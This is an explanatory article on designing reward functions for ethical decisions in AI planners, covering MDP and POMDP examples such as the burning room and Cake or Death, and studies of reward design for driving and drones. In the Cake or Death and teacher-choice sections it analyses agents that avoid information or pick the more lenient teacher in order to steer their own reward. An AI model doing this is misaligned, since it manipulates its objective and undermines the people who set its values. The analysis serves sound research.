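# Designing rewards for ethical decisions in AI planners

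## What a reward function asks its designer to decide

Machine ethics is the branch of AI research that tries to build moral considerations into the choices a machine makes. It deals with the machine's conduct rather than that of the people who use it. For example, it covers whether a hospital robot should slow down for a visitor while a patient waits for medicine, but not whether the hospital should replace its porters with robots. In *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?*, a position paper of June 2025, Vishwanath and Slavkovik separate the field from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. They write that machine ethics mostly starts from moral philosophy, while alignment researchers more often look for values on which people agree.

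Some philosophers doubt that machine ethics is a coherent idea. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that weak versions credit a machine with "having an ethics" on grounds that would not normally suffice, such as behaviour with no reflection behind it. Strong versions describe artificial moral agents, which may not exist. Engineers tend to work around the problem with a ranking that James Moor proposed in 2006. A cash machine is honest in the sense that its programmers made it count correctly, though nothing in it represents honesty. An explicit ethical agent represents moral considerations and calculates with them, and a full ethical agent also has free will and consciousness. *Computational Machine Ethics*, a 2025 survey of the field by Zhong, Song and colleagues, mainly covers explicit agents. A planner, a program that chooses a course of action by predicting outcomes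 and comparing their value, can be an explicit ethical agent if some of the values it compares are moral ones.

### A robot in a hospital corridor

Suppose a robot carries medicines down a corridor from a hospital pharmacy to a ward. People sometimes step out of a side passage halfway along. The robot can drive past the passage at full speed or slow down, which adds a minute to the trip.

Engineers usually write such a problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP, which has states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward function. Here the states record where the robot is, whether it still carries the medicine and whether anyone is standing in the corridor. The actions are to drive fast, drive slowly or wait. The transition probabilities, written P(s′ | s, a), give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. For example, driving fast past the passage might end at the ward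 99 times in 100 and in a collision once. The reward function, R(s, a, s′), gives a number to each step. The designer might set −1 for every minute that passes and −100 for hitting someone.

"Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. If it matters morally that the robot has already kept this patient waiting twice today, the designer has to include that fact in the state, because the reward function can depend only on the state, the action and the next state.

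The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A policy, π, is a rule that gives either an action or a probability for each action in every state. The optimal policy, π*, has the highest expected return, which is the average return over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

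There are two broad ways of finding it. If the designer knows the transition probabilities, the planner can calculate. It gives each state a value, V(s), equal to the best expected return available from there:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

So the value of standing at the side passage depends on the values of the places the robot might reach next. The planner starts from a rough guess and applies the equation to every state repeatedly until the values stop changing. The best action in each state is then the one that gives the maximum in that equation.

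In reinforcement learning the program does without the transition probabilities and learns by trial. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) of how much return follows from each action in each state. After every step it moves the relevant entry part of the way towards what it has just experienced:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward received and α sets how far the entry moves. When the table is too large to fill, as it would be for chess, a neural network estimates the entries instead.

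Both methods look for the policy with the highest expected return, and neither can start until someone supplies the rewards. They differ in where their knowledge of the corridor comes from. With the same reward function and enough experience, the learning robot ends up driving past the passage the way the calculating robot does. But it has to hit people, at least in a simulator, to learn that doing so carries a penalty of 100. Some researchers therefore also require the agent to behave acceptably during training.

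### What a minute is worth

Take the robot at the side passage, with a cost of 1 for each minute of delay and 100 for a collision. Slowing down costs 1 for certain. Driving on at full speed, if the chance of hitting someone is p, costs 100p on average. Full speed has the better expected return whenever 100p is less than 1, so the robot accepts up to a 1% chance of a collision in order to save one minute. Raise the cost of a collision to 1,000 and the limit falls to 0.1%. In general the robot accepts a risk of up to

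p = (cost of the delay) / (cost of the collision)

This ratio is an exchange rate that sets how much of one good the robot will give up for one unit of another. If the robot passes fifty times a day at the highest risk it will tolerate, it hits someone about every two days under the first reward function and about every twenty days under the second.

An engineer may have set the collision penalty at 100 because it was round and looked large next to 1, or because it was enough to keep the robot off the walls in a simulator. The numbers still set an exchange rate between every pair of outcomes they are assigned to. If waking a sleeping patient carries a penalty of 5, then one collision counts the same as twenty wakings, and the robot will accept up to a 5% risk of hitting a visitor to avoid waking a patient. The best policy depends on the ratios between rewards, so multiplying them all by the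 same positive factor does not change it.

The discount factor, γ, also sets how much later outcomes count relative to present ones. With γ at 0.99 per minute, a collision an hour away counts as about 55 instead of 100. With γ at 0.9, it counts as about 0.18, less than one minute of delay now. A discount factor below 1 also keeps the sum finite when a run has no end, so an engineer may choose one for purely mathematical reasons and incidentally decide how much the next hour's visitors count.

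### Can better numbers fix it?

An obvious response is to choose the numbers with more care. Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, tried this on a medical robot that looks after three patients' rooms and must return now and then to a charging station. Patients call it for anything from a glass of water to a resuscitation. The call does not tell the robot which, because patients might otherwise mark every request as urgent, so the robot works from probabilities. Given what it knows, θ, it picks the option φ with the highest expected utility:

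EU(φ | θ) = Σ P(ω | θ, φ) · U(ω)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes ω, and U(ω) is the number the designer gave to each outcome. If the reward for saving a patient exceeds the penalty for a flat battery, the reward function ranks human lives above keeping the robot running, which seems right.

They then put the robot in a room with a patient who needs resuscitating. It has enough charge to resuscitate the patient but not to return to the charging station afterwards, and it expects more emergencies later. To use invented numbers, suppose a rescue earns a reward of v, a flat battery carries a penalty of 50, and two later emergencies are each 90% likely and can only be attended by a charged robot. Staying then has an expected reward of v − 50, and leaving has an expected reward of 1.8v. The robot leaves to recharge for any positive v, because raising v also raises the expected reward from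 the later rescues.

Baum and colleagues write that at least some ethicists would call this wrong, and that even those who disagree should hesitate to build such a robot, since people who saw it leave would stop trusting it. They acknowledge that adjusting the utilities might be all that machine ethics requires if the machine were a complete moral agent and consequentialism (the view that only consequences make an act right or wrong) were true, because such a machine would count the loss of trust among the consequences. A designer could imitate this by adding a penalty for abandoning a patient. But the designer would have to choose the size of the penalty, and whatever the size, enough expected patients later on would outweigh it. Baum and colleagues conclude that the robot needs explicit prohibitions in addition to its utilities.

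### Three decisions

The designer of a moral reward function decides which outcomes to score, how the scores compare, and whose outcomes count. Programmers may make these decisions without noticing, and published systems contain examples of each.

An agent incurs no penalty for an outcome to which its designer has assigned no number. In 2022, Rosselló-Marín and colleagues built a conversational agent that asks people survey questions while they play a game. According to Zhong and colleagues, the agent incurs a penalty whenever it asks a question while the player is absorbed. Without that term, the agent would have no reason to wait. A robot that Winfield and colleagues described in 2014 rates the predicted danger to a person from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), but its scale does not cover embarrassment or broken promises.

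Comparing actions by their scores can undo a principle that the designer meant to respect. Van Dang and colleagues (2017) gave a home robot a version of Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics: do not harm people, obey them unless that would cause harm, and protect yourself unless that conflicts with either duty. The laws have a strict order, but the robot gives each possible action a score from −5 to 5 under each law and adds the three scores. An action with −5 for harm, 5 for obedience and 5 for self-protection would therefore total 5 and rank above a harmless action that totals 4. Such a case may never have arisen in the robot's task, which was deciding whether to carry out a food order given someone's health, but the scoring method allows it.

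The designer also decides whose outcomes count. In Jeremy, an early program that Anderson and colleagues wrote in 2005, the user listed the people an action would affect and estimated how much pleasure or displeasure each would feel and how likely it was. The program then recommended the action with the greatest net pleasure, so anyone left off the list had no influence on the result. The corridor robot has the same gap if its penalty for delay covers only its own delivery and leaves out the nurse stuck behind it.

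The designer also chooses how to express an ethical concern such as safety. If safety is one term in a total reward, a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. If it is a constraint, the policy must respect it no matter how much reward it would gain by breaking it. The designer can also score safety separately from other goals, such as speed, without deciding how to weigh one against the other.

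### How common the method is

Researchers who use reinforcement learning usually bring ethics in by changing the reward. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviewed papers published before January 2024 and sorted them by which part of the learning system the researchers had altered. In 22 of the 35 papers classified this way, they altered the reward function. In eight, they altered the policy, in some cases along with the reward. Many of the reviewed papers add a moral reward to the ordinary one for profit or efficiency. Others treat ethics as a constraint, or as the benefit of a whole group of agents.

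Within machine ethics, reward design is the dominant method only in reinforcement learning. Zhong and colleagues sort systems by technique and list about 25 that reason in formal logic, five that rely on utility scores and six that use reinforcement learning. They also call judging actions by their consequences, often with utility values, "a popular, if not the most popular, choice". The two findings are compatible because several of the logical systems encode consequentialist principles.

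A reward function is appealing for ethical decisions partly because a number always yields a choice. In *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) describe the problems with using rules alone: nobody has a general definition of "harm" that a robot could apply everywhere, and two rules can conflict and leave the machine stuck. They favour a mixture in which the designer states a moral principle, for instance as a reward, and the agent learns by experience how to act on it. When speed and safety conflict, a robot that compares returns can still decide, because its reward sets an exchange rate between them.

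Sources differ on how far a reward function commits its designer to a moral theory. Vishwanath and Slavkovik argue that AI in its current form is utilitarian by design because it maximises a numerical function, though they grant that engineers can add norms and constraints. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) makes the milder claim that rewarding outcomes "tends to align naturally" with consequentialism. The milder claim is safer because R(s, a, s′) includes the action, so a designer can penalise a lie even when it does no damage. But a large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty in a single sum, so such a penalty cannot make lying absolutely unacceptable.

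Most of the researchers reviewed by Vishwanath and colleagues did not state which ethics they meant, and most did not say who had decided it. The reviewers had to assign theories themselves and counted a paper as consequentialist if it mentioned no explicit rules or norms, so their tally of moral theories partly reflects that convention. They also found that teams seldom tested their agents in the same settings and generally compared an ethical agent with one that had no ethics at all. Such a comparison can show that a moral reward changes behaviour, but it gives no reason to prefer one set of reward values to another.

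## The burning room: moral preferences written as a table of numbers

A designer who writes a moral reward function may not know what the people around the robot care about, and the robot will not know either. In *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) proposed that a robot should plan as if the right moral values were a hidden fact about the world, and should look for evidence about them when that evidence is worth the effort of getting it. They illustrated the idea with two toy dilemmas small enough to check by hand.

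### Moral values as a hidden fact

A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, models an agent that cannot directly see which state it is in, as it could in an ordinary MDP. It adds to the MDP a set of possible observations and an observation function, O(ω | s′, a), which gives the probability that the agent observes ω when action a takes it to state s′. The agent starts with a belief, b, which gives a probability b(s) to each state it might be in, and it revises that belief as observations come in. Its policy chooses actions based on everything it has observed so far.

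To score a policy π, the planner works out the expected return Vπ(s) as if each state s were the true one, and then averages the results according to its belief:

value of π = Σ b(s) · Vπ(s)

A policy that begins with a question can do different things after different answers, so it may score higher than any policy that acts immediately. The planner therefore needs no separate reward for asking questions. A question is worth asking when the better choices that follow add more to the score than asking takes away.

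Abel and colleagues put the moral values into the state. In the burning-room problem, for example, two states both have a fire, but the owner cares more about the robot in one and more about the object inside the room in the other. The reward function covers both states and never changes, but the robot doesn't know which state it is in.

### Cake or Death

The first example comes from *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015), which borrowed it from a comedy sketch by Eddie Izzard. An agent thinks baking cakes for people and killing people are equally likely to be right. It can bake one cake, kill three people, or ask a companion which is right, without penalty. Baking the cake earns a reward of 1 if baking is right, and killing three people earns 3 if killing is right. The wrong action earns 0.

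- Baking at once is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.
- Killing at once is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.
- Asking and then doing what the companion says is right is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

So the agent asks. Killing comes second only because the table sets no penalty for wrongful killing. If three wrongful deaths carried a penalty above 2, killing without asking would be worth less than baking without asking, and asking would still be worth 2.

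Armstrong introduced the problem to show how easily a designer can get this seemingly obvious result wrong. His "naive" agent knows that it will follow the companion's answer, but it judges its future actions by its current values. At present it gives cake and death half weight each, so a future in which it bakes is worth 0.5 and a future in which it kills is worth 1.5. These futures are equally likely if it asks, so asking is worth 1. Not asking is worth 1.5, because the agent will then kill three people, so it avoids asking. *Cake, or death!*, an online post about the same problem, corrects this by having the agent value a cake at 1 in any world where the companion has said that cake is right. This raises the value of asking to 2.

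A subtler fault can remain after this correction. Suppose the agent has worked out that the companion would say "cake", but its own values stay at fifty-fifty until it hears the answer. Asking is then worth 1, since it will end in a cake, while not asking is still worth 1.5, so the agent deliberately avoids asking. To rule this out, Armstrong proposed "conservation of expected ethics", the condition that no action may change the agent's average expectation of which values will turn out to be correct. He then found that the condition also had to hold given any other fact the agent might learn.

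This trick doesn't work in the POMDP, where the agent "cannot make its objective easier by avoiding information", as Abel and colleagues put it. The companion's answer depends on the hidden state, so an agent that can predict the answer "cake" must already believe that it is in the state where baking is right. Killing is then worth 0 to the agent, whether or not it asks.

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, assess the example with tools from the branch of philosophy that studies what words such as "right" and "reason" mean in any domain. They approve of the "true" ethical utility function because it provides a standard for judging the agent's behaviour moral or immoral. Many other systems blend moral penalties with ordinary rewards and so provide no such standard. But they find the moral theory in the example very odd, since it implies that killing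 three people is the best thing to do in one of the states. They also object that the agent's policy is called "sensible" because it maximises expected reward, which they think has little to do with whether it is morally right. This last objection seems weaker, because the only reward in Cake or Death is the moral one, so maximising its expected value is a way of trying to do right without knowing what is right. The agent is still only as moral as the function it was given. Knoks and Slavkovik also count it as a weakness that the agent has no aim apart from acting morally.

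### The burning room

In the second example, a valuable object is in a room that may be on fire. Its owner doesn't want to fetch it and sends a robot. The robot can take a short route, which passes through the fire if there is one, or a long route that avoids it. It can also ask the owner whether the object or the robot matters more. Abel and colleagues adapted the dilemma from work by Briggs and Scheutz on robots that refuse unsafe instructions.

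Each state is described by five yes-or-no facts: whether the room is on fire, whether the robot is destroyed, whether the object is destroyed, whether the owner cares more about the robot, and whether the object has reached the owner safely. The rewards are as follows.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The object is lost | −10 |
| The robot retrieves the object by the short route | 10 |
| The robot retrieves the object by the long route | 6 |
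| The robot is lost, and the owner values the object more | −5 |
| The robot is lost, and the owner values the robot more | −20 |
| The robot asks | −0.5 |

If there is a fire, the short route destroys the robot with probability 0.7. The long route is slower, and the delay lets the object burn with probability 0.05.

This table already settles several moral questions. The penalty for losing the object is twice the penalty for losing the robot for one kind of owner, and half of it for the other. Speed is worth 4 points, the difference between 10 and 6, which is most of what the robot is worth to an owner who prefers the object. Abel and colleagues introduce the dilemma by saying that a can of soda would not justify risking the robot but a beloved pet would. In the table, however, the penalty for losing the object is 10 whatever the object is, and the owner's preference changes only the penalty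 for losing the robot. If the object is a pet, the table has no separate entry for its interest in surviving.

Abel and colleagues conclude that the robot should take the short route if there is no fire. If there is a fire, it should ask, then take the short route for an owner who prefers the object and the long route for one who prefers the robot. The first conclusion is right because, with no fire, the short route earns 10 and the long one 6. Whether the second is right depends on how likely the robot initially thinks each preference is, which they don't specify for this example.

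### Should the robot ask?

The remaining calculations in this example use the published rewards and probabilities, but they are a check that does not appear in the 2016 paper. They ignore discounting, and p is the probability that the owner values the object more.

Abel and colleagues print these values for a room on fire: 5.7 for the long route with either owner, 6.5 for the short route if the owner prefers the object, and −11 for the short route if the owner prefers the robot. Asking costs 0.5 and then secures the better route for that owner. The three options are therefore worth:

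- long route: 5.7
- short route: 6.5p − 11(1 − p) = 17.5p − 11
- asking: −0.5 + 6.5p + 5.7(1 − p) = 5.2 + 0.8p

Asking beats the long route when 0.8p is more than 0.5, which means p is above 0.625. It beats the short route when p is below about 0.97, so the robot should ask when p is between those limits. At even odds, the belief that the agent had in Cake or Death, asking is worth 5.6 and the long route 5.7, so the robot should take the long route without asking.

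The reason is that the answer often makes no difference. A robot that would otherwise take the long route gains from asking only if the owner prefers the object, and then it gains 0.8. At even odds, the average gain is 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 penalty for asking.

The choice of policies that Abel and colleagues compared may explain why the long route's win went unnoticed. They evaluated a policy that always takes the long route, one that always takes the short route, and one that asks when there is a fire and takes the short route when there isn't. In a footnote, they dismissed policies that respond to the fire without asking as uninteresting. One of these takes the long route when there is a fire and the short route otherwise, and at even odds it does better than the policy that asks.

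Discounting further weakens the case for asking, because asking delays any fetching by a step. With the printed values, asking is never the best choice if the discount factor is below about 0.96 per step, whatever the robot believes about the owner.

Some of the printed values also do not follow from the reward table. The value of 5.7 for the long route is 0.95 × 6, which omits the penalty of 10 for a burned object. Including the penalty gives 5.7 − 0.05 × 10 = 5.2. The value of −11 for the short route is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20, which counts the delivery reward only if the robot survives. But the value of 6.5 is 10 − 0.7 × 5, which counts the reward even if the robot burns.

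The table allows either reading. It is laid out as a list of cases, and several can apply at once, for example when the robot burns but the object survives. A designer could add up all the rewards that apply, or could let the loss of the robot replace the reward for delivery. The results, with the penalty for a burnt object restored in the last two columns, are:

| In a fire | As printed | All rewards added, object survives | Robot's loss replaces delivery |
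|---|---|---|---|
| Long route | 5.7 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Short route, owner prefers the object | 6.5 | 6.5 | −0.5 |
| Short route, owner prefers the robot | −11 | −4 | −11 |
| Asking is best if p is between | 0.63 and 0.97 | 0.38 and 0.95 | never |
| Best choice at even odds | long route | ask | long route |

If the penalty for losing the robot is added to the delivery reward, asking has an expected reward of 4.7 + 1.3p. At even odds that is 5.35, compared with 5.2 for the long route, so Abel and colleagues' recommendation holds. If the penalty replaces the delivery reward, the long route is better for both kinds of owner, and the robot would give up reward for an answer that could not change what it does.

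A programmer might also write the table as a chain of tests that stops at the first one that applies. Whenever the robot took the short route and the object survived, the program would award 10 without checking whether the robot was destroyed. If the object always survived, this robot would run into the fire for any owner.

All of these robots share one table and one set of probabilities. They differ in what happens to the delivery reward when the robot burns, which a reader could easily take for a detail of notation. Because of this difference, one robot asks, one goes round, and one runs straight in. Checking whether −20 is a reasonable penalty for losing a valued robot would not reveal the difference, and someone would have to work out what the planner will do to find it.

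Even when it is settled how to interpret the table, the numbers can lead the robot to make choices its designer might not expect. If all the rewards are added together, the short route is worth 10 − 5q for an owner who prefers the object, where q is the chance that the fire destroys the robot. This is more than the long route's value of 5.2 for any q below 0.96. So the robot would accept a 95% chance of destruction to deliver the object sooner and avoid a 5% risk of losing it. Designers of larger systems often find such surprises by running the planner and changing the numbers until the behaviour looks right.

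### What the framework offers

Abel and colleagues argued against the rule-based systems of the time. One such system, a robot by Briggs and Scheutz, checks an instruction against a list of logical conditions, including whether it would violate a norm, and can refuse. But someone has to write every norm in advance, and the robot has no way to act sensibly when it is unsure which norm applies. The medical adviser MedEthEx could learn from examples which duties outrank others, but it still needed a list of duties to start with. A POMDP agent can learn about values and act on them in the same run. Its designers can also use existing methods for learning from demonstrations, human approval and disapproval, or ordinary language, since each supplies observations about the hidden values. They still have to specify which values are possible and how each would affect what people do.

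They also argue that the agent will not do too much harm to learn what is right. For example, they write that it would not perform horrible medical experiments on people to find out whether such experiments are unethical. This follows only if the agent already expects the experiments to do more harm than the knowledge is worth. An agent that thought them probably harmless, or that stood to gain a very large reward from knowing the answer, might perform them. As with the robot and the fire, the protection depends on the beliefs and numbers the designer supplies.

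Researchers have since studied hidden objectives on a much larger scale. In what they now call an assistance game, a person and an assistant work towards the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work mostly used simple goals, such as collecting lemons, and about ten possible rewards or fewer. The paper's own test environment has roughly 10⁴⁰⁰ possible rewards.

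*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the ask-or-act comparison to assistants built on language models. Its method, REVOIR, lists a few guesses about what the user wants, predicts how the user would answer a question under each guess, and estimates how much the answer would improve the result. It asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of the question and the reply. The team tested it on simulated cooking tasks in which the user has unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, against 44% for a model that other researchers had specially trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions.

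They also compared it, on ambiguous factual questions, with methods that ask in order to reduce uncertainty. Those methods were nearly as accurate when the assistant had only one chance to answer, but they needed more questions. The burning room shows why the two aims differ. The robot is most uncertain about its owner's preference when p is 0.5, but on the printed values a question is worth most when p is about 0.95. At that point the robot is nearly sure that the owner prefers the object, but a mistake would carry a very large penalty.

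Ordinary reasoning models did not make this calculation unprompted. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that these models asked for fewer clarifications when they were set to reason more, apparently because they used the extra reasoning to improve their answers to questions they might have misunderstood. REVOIR asked less when a user could easily correct a wrong answer afterwards. This is sensible for a factual question, but a later correction would not help a robot that has already burnt. Language models played the users in these experiments, so we don't yet know how well the method suits real people.

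### Who should teach the robot?

Abel and colleagues list five open problems. One is that finding the best policy for a POMDP is intractable even over a fixed number of steps, and no algorithm can do it in general over an unlimited run. They therefore want approximate methods with a guaranteed limit on how far an agent can stray from the best ethical behaviour. The robot also has to deal with people whose aims conflict with its own, and to explain its plans in a way people can follow. More speculatively, they suggest that the same framework could help make claims about runaway machine intelligence precise.

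The remaining problem is how to teach the robot. In both examples it can ask one person, who always knows the answer and tells the truth. With several people, someone has to decide whose answers count. Abel and colleagues mention that one person could teach the robot and take responsibility for what it does, or that the robot could learn everyone's preferences and maximise some combination of them. Under the second option, the designer has to decide how much weight each person gets, which is a moral choice that the robot cannot settle by asking. That choice is harder if the teachers follow different moral theories, because there may be no common scale for comparing outcomes across them.

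Disagreement between teachers also casts doubt on the idea that the right values are a fact to be discovered. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, imagine a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts whatever the parent says. Banking is the easier way to earn reward, with 10 for banking and 1 for medicine. If the parents are certain to agree, the child can learn which career is right by asking either of them, and cannot influence the answer. But if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose its own career by choosing whom to ask, and a child that maximises reward will ask its mother.

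Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "uninfluenceable" if the right reward depends only on the environment and not on what the agent does. The hidden state in the burning room meets this condition, because the owner prefers either the object or the robot before the robot asks. The condition would fail if two owners disagreed and the robot adopted the view of whichever one it consulted. A robot that prefers an easy job would then have a reason to consult the owner whose answer makes the job easier.

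## Drones and cars: where the numbers come from

Most designers find the numbers in a reward function by trial and error, adjusting them after each round of training. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 experienced practitioners, and 92% had designed their latest reward function this way. When some of the numbers represent moral considerations, such as how much an injury counts, this method makes their values depend partly on quirks of training. Researchers have also tried taking the numbers from scientific models and from records of what people do.

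### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

Booth and colleagues watched 30 people with a background in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, design a reward for a small task. An agent moves around a grid of 16 or 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten, it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step. The aim is for it to be hungry on as few of 200 steps as possible. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings, and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

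One simple, correct reward function gave the agent 1 for every step without hunger and 0 for every other step. All the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of participants added some reward or penalty to guide the agent, such as a bonus for not being thirsty.

On average they tried 4.1 different reward functions. Of the reward functions they finally chose, 83% would lead a perfect maximiser to behave correctly when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% would when the two were in opposite corners.

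The most common mistake, made by 83% of participants, was to grade each situation by how good or bad it seemed. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. Each grade looks reasonable by itself, but together they can make never eating the best policy. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. An agent that goes to eat earns about 2.7 on the way there and about 10 while it eats, since thirst takes ten steps on average to return. It then loses 9 walking back hungry and thirsty, for a total of 3.7 over 28 steps. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 a step, or 8.4 over the same time.

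Someone writing a moral reward could easily do the same and ask how bad a broken promise is compared with a broken arm. The answer may be a fair judgement of the two events, but a planner adds up rewards over a whole run, so a small good it can collect at every step may outweigh a serious harm that happens once. Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards accumulate.

Trial and error also ties a reward function to the program the designer happened to be training. Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward functions for the same task, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8, and ranked the functions by how well the agents did. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. Of the 22 participants whose work allowed the comparison, 15 had discarded a reward function that did much better than their final choice with at least one of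 three standard algorithms. A collision penalty that produces careful driving in one laboratory may therefore produce careless driving in another, even if both laboratories want the same thing.

### What a crash costs

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 papers in which researchers had trained driving agents. They reconstructed ten of the reward functions in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers. These ten date from 2017 to 2020, and their agents all drove in simulators or video games. The eight teams that explained how they chose their numbers had all used trial and error.

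Most of the penalties for a collision are between 10 and 100. One starts at 500 and grows with the square of the car's speed, passing 1,000 well below walking pace. Two others are 1 or less. But the size of a penalty means little unless we know what rewards the agent can get, so the table compares five of the penalties with the reward for driving at a good speed, using Knox and colleagues' assumptions about speed and timing.

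| Driving task | Penalty for a collision | Reward for driving | Driving time that cancels the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | 10 | 4.9 per tenth of a second | 0.2 seconds |
| Motorway | 10 | 1 per thirtieth of a second | 0.3 seconds |
| Town streets, with a target speed | 1 | 1 per tenth of a second | 0.1 seconds |
| Town streets, with a speed reward | 100 for a vehicle or pedestrian | 60 per tenth of a second | 0.2 seconds |
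| Town streets, with a distance reward | 0.00002 for total damage | 1 per metre | about a millionth of a second |

A crash also ends the run, so the agent loses whatever it would have earned afterwards. In all five cases this loss deters the agent more than the penalty does. But it gives the agent no reason to stay parked when a drive is certain to end in a crash. Knox and colleagues tested for this by comparing the return from a drive that crashes halfway with the return from leaving the car parked. They could make the comparison for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven gave the crash the higher return. (One of the seven came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.) For example, with the distance reward in the last row of the table, a one-kilometre trip that crashes halfway earns about 501, and a parked car earns 0.

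For the other two functions, Knox and colleagues worked out how much risk the agent would accept. They looked for the probability of success, p, at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

One of these functions is for a car crossing an intersection. It gives −10 for a collision, 1 for getting across and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. A crash halfway across therefore returns −10.1, a successful crossing returns 0.8, and staying put until the 20-second limit returns −1. This makes p about 0.83, so the agent will set off even when it expects to crash on about one crossing in six. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so this allows one crash every 0.11 km.

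The other function is for a car driving through a crowd. Its crash penalty grows with speed and equals 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is in metres per second. Here p is 0.96 and the drives are 40 metres long, which allows one crash every 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues print a return of −515.71 for the crash, which omits the speed term. But their value of p fits the full penalty, which gives a return of about −2,342.

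Knox and colleagues compared these limits with the crash rates of American drivers. They estimated that under even the strictest of the nine functions, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 would be acceptable. The comparison is rough, but a factor of 2,000 leaves a lot of room for error. The drivers' rates count police-reported crashes in ordinary traffic, whereas the car is simulated and moves through a crowd at walking pace. The figure for drunk teenagers is also an estimate, which Knox and colleagues got by multiplying the crash rate of that age group by 37.

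The designers had a practical reason to keep penalties low. An untrained agent crashes constantly, and if the penalty for each crash is too large, it may learn to stay parked and never improve. Knox and colleagues accept that this happens but argue that the reward should describe what people want from the finished car, regardless of how well it currently drives. They suggest choosing a collision penalty that would be acceptable on a real road, starting training with a smaller one, and raising it to the full value as the driving improves.

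They also suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the designer doesn't have to invent weights. Governments put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, which they scale up to the "value of a statistical life". The US Department of Transportation set it at $11.6 million in 2020. A penalty based on that figure would at least have a public justification, but it would still rest on a moral judgement about what to pay for safety, made by a government department instead of a programmer. Someone would also have to price the effects on people outside the car. None of the ten functions counts their delays.

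### Models in place of intuition

In *ME* (short for "modelled ethics"), Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025) looked for numbers in the sciences. Ecologists, for instance, use mathematical models when they decide whether to cull an invasive species, and Rigley and colleagues argue that a machine making such decisions should learn from the same models. They still expect people to choose the moral principle, but they want the model to translate it into numbers, which would cut out what they call "the error-prone middle human".

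The tests used three simulated drones. One carries aid across a disaster area, one crosses a game reserve, and one takes a defibrillator to a person in cardiac arrest. Each job had five 20-by-20 grids with random start and end points. On each grid, five Q-learning agents trained with hand-set rewards and one with a reward from a model, for a total of 90 training runs.

A single programmer set all the hand-made rewards and revised them over five rounds per job. Rigley and colleagues considered five rounds generous because they understood Booth and colleagues to have found that experts needed about four attempts to design an effective reward. But the experts in that study made four attempts, and more than half of them still ended with a reward that failed in some layouts.

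All three model-based rewards have the same form. The drone receives 50 for reaching its destination and μ(s′) for entering any other cell, where μ comes from the model. The defibrillator drone uses a formula for the chance that a patient survives if the defibrillator arrives after t minutes:

survival(t) = 0.549 · t^(−0.584)

This gives a survival rate of 55% after one minute, 37% after two and 21% after five. For each cell, t is the flying time from there to the patient, plus a minute for packing and setting up. The researchers then subtracted the highest survival rate on the grid from each cell's rate, so that only the destination has a positive reward.

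The resulting drone did better than the average drone with a hand-set reward but only equalled the best ones. The most effective hand-set reward was −1 for every cell. With either reward the drone should take a shortest route, and no reward can improve on that. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the hand-set agents had a discount factor of 0.6 and the model-based agent had 0.9.

### Disturbing the animals

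For the game reserve, Rigley and colleagues used the Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard description of how predators and prey affect each other's numbers:

dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x/K) − a·x·y

dy/dt = β·x·y − D·y

Here x is the number of prey and y the number of predators. Prey multiply at rate r until they approach K, the most that the land can support, and predators kill them at a rate set by a. Predators increase with the prey they catch, at a rate set by β, and die at rate D. For each cell, the researchers ran the model once with the animals undisturbed and once with the populations that would remain after a drone had frightened some away. They took the numbers from published observations of how African mammals react to drones. The reward is minus the difference between the two results:

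μ(s′) = −√((LV_ideal(s′) − LV_real(s′))²)

The model-based drone disturbed no wildlife on any of the five grids. The drones with hand-set rewards often did, although those rewards included a penalty for it.

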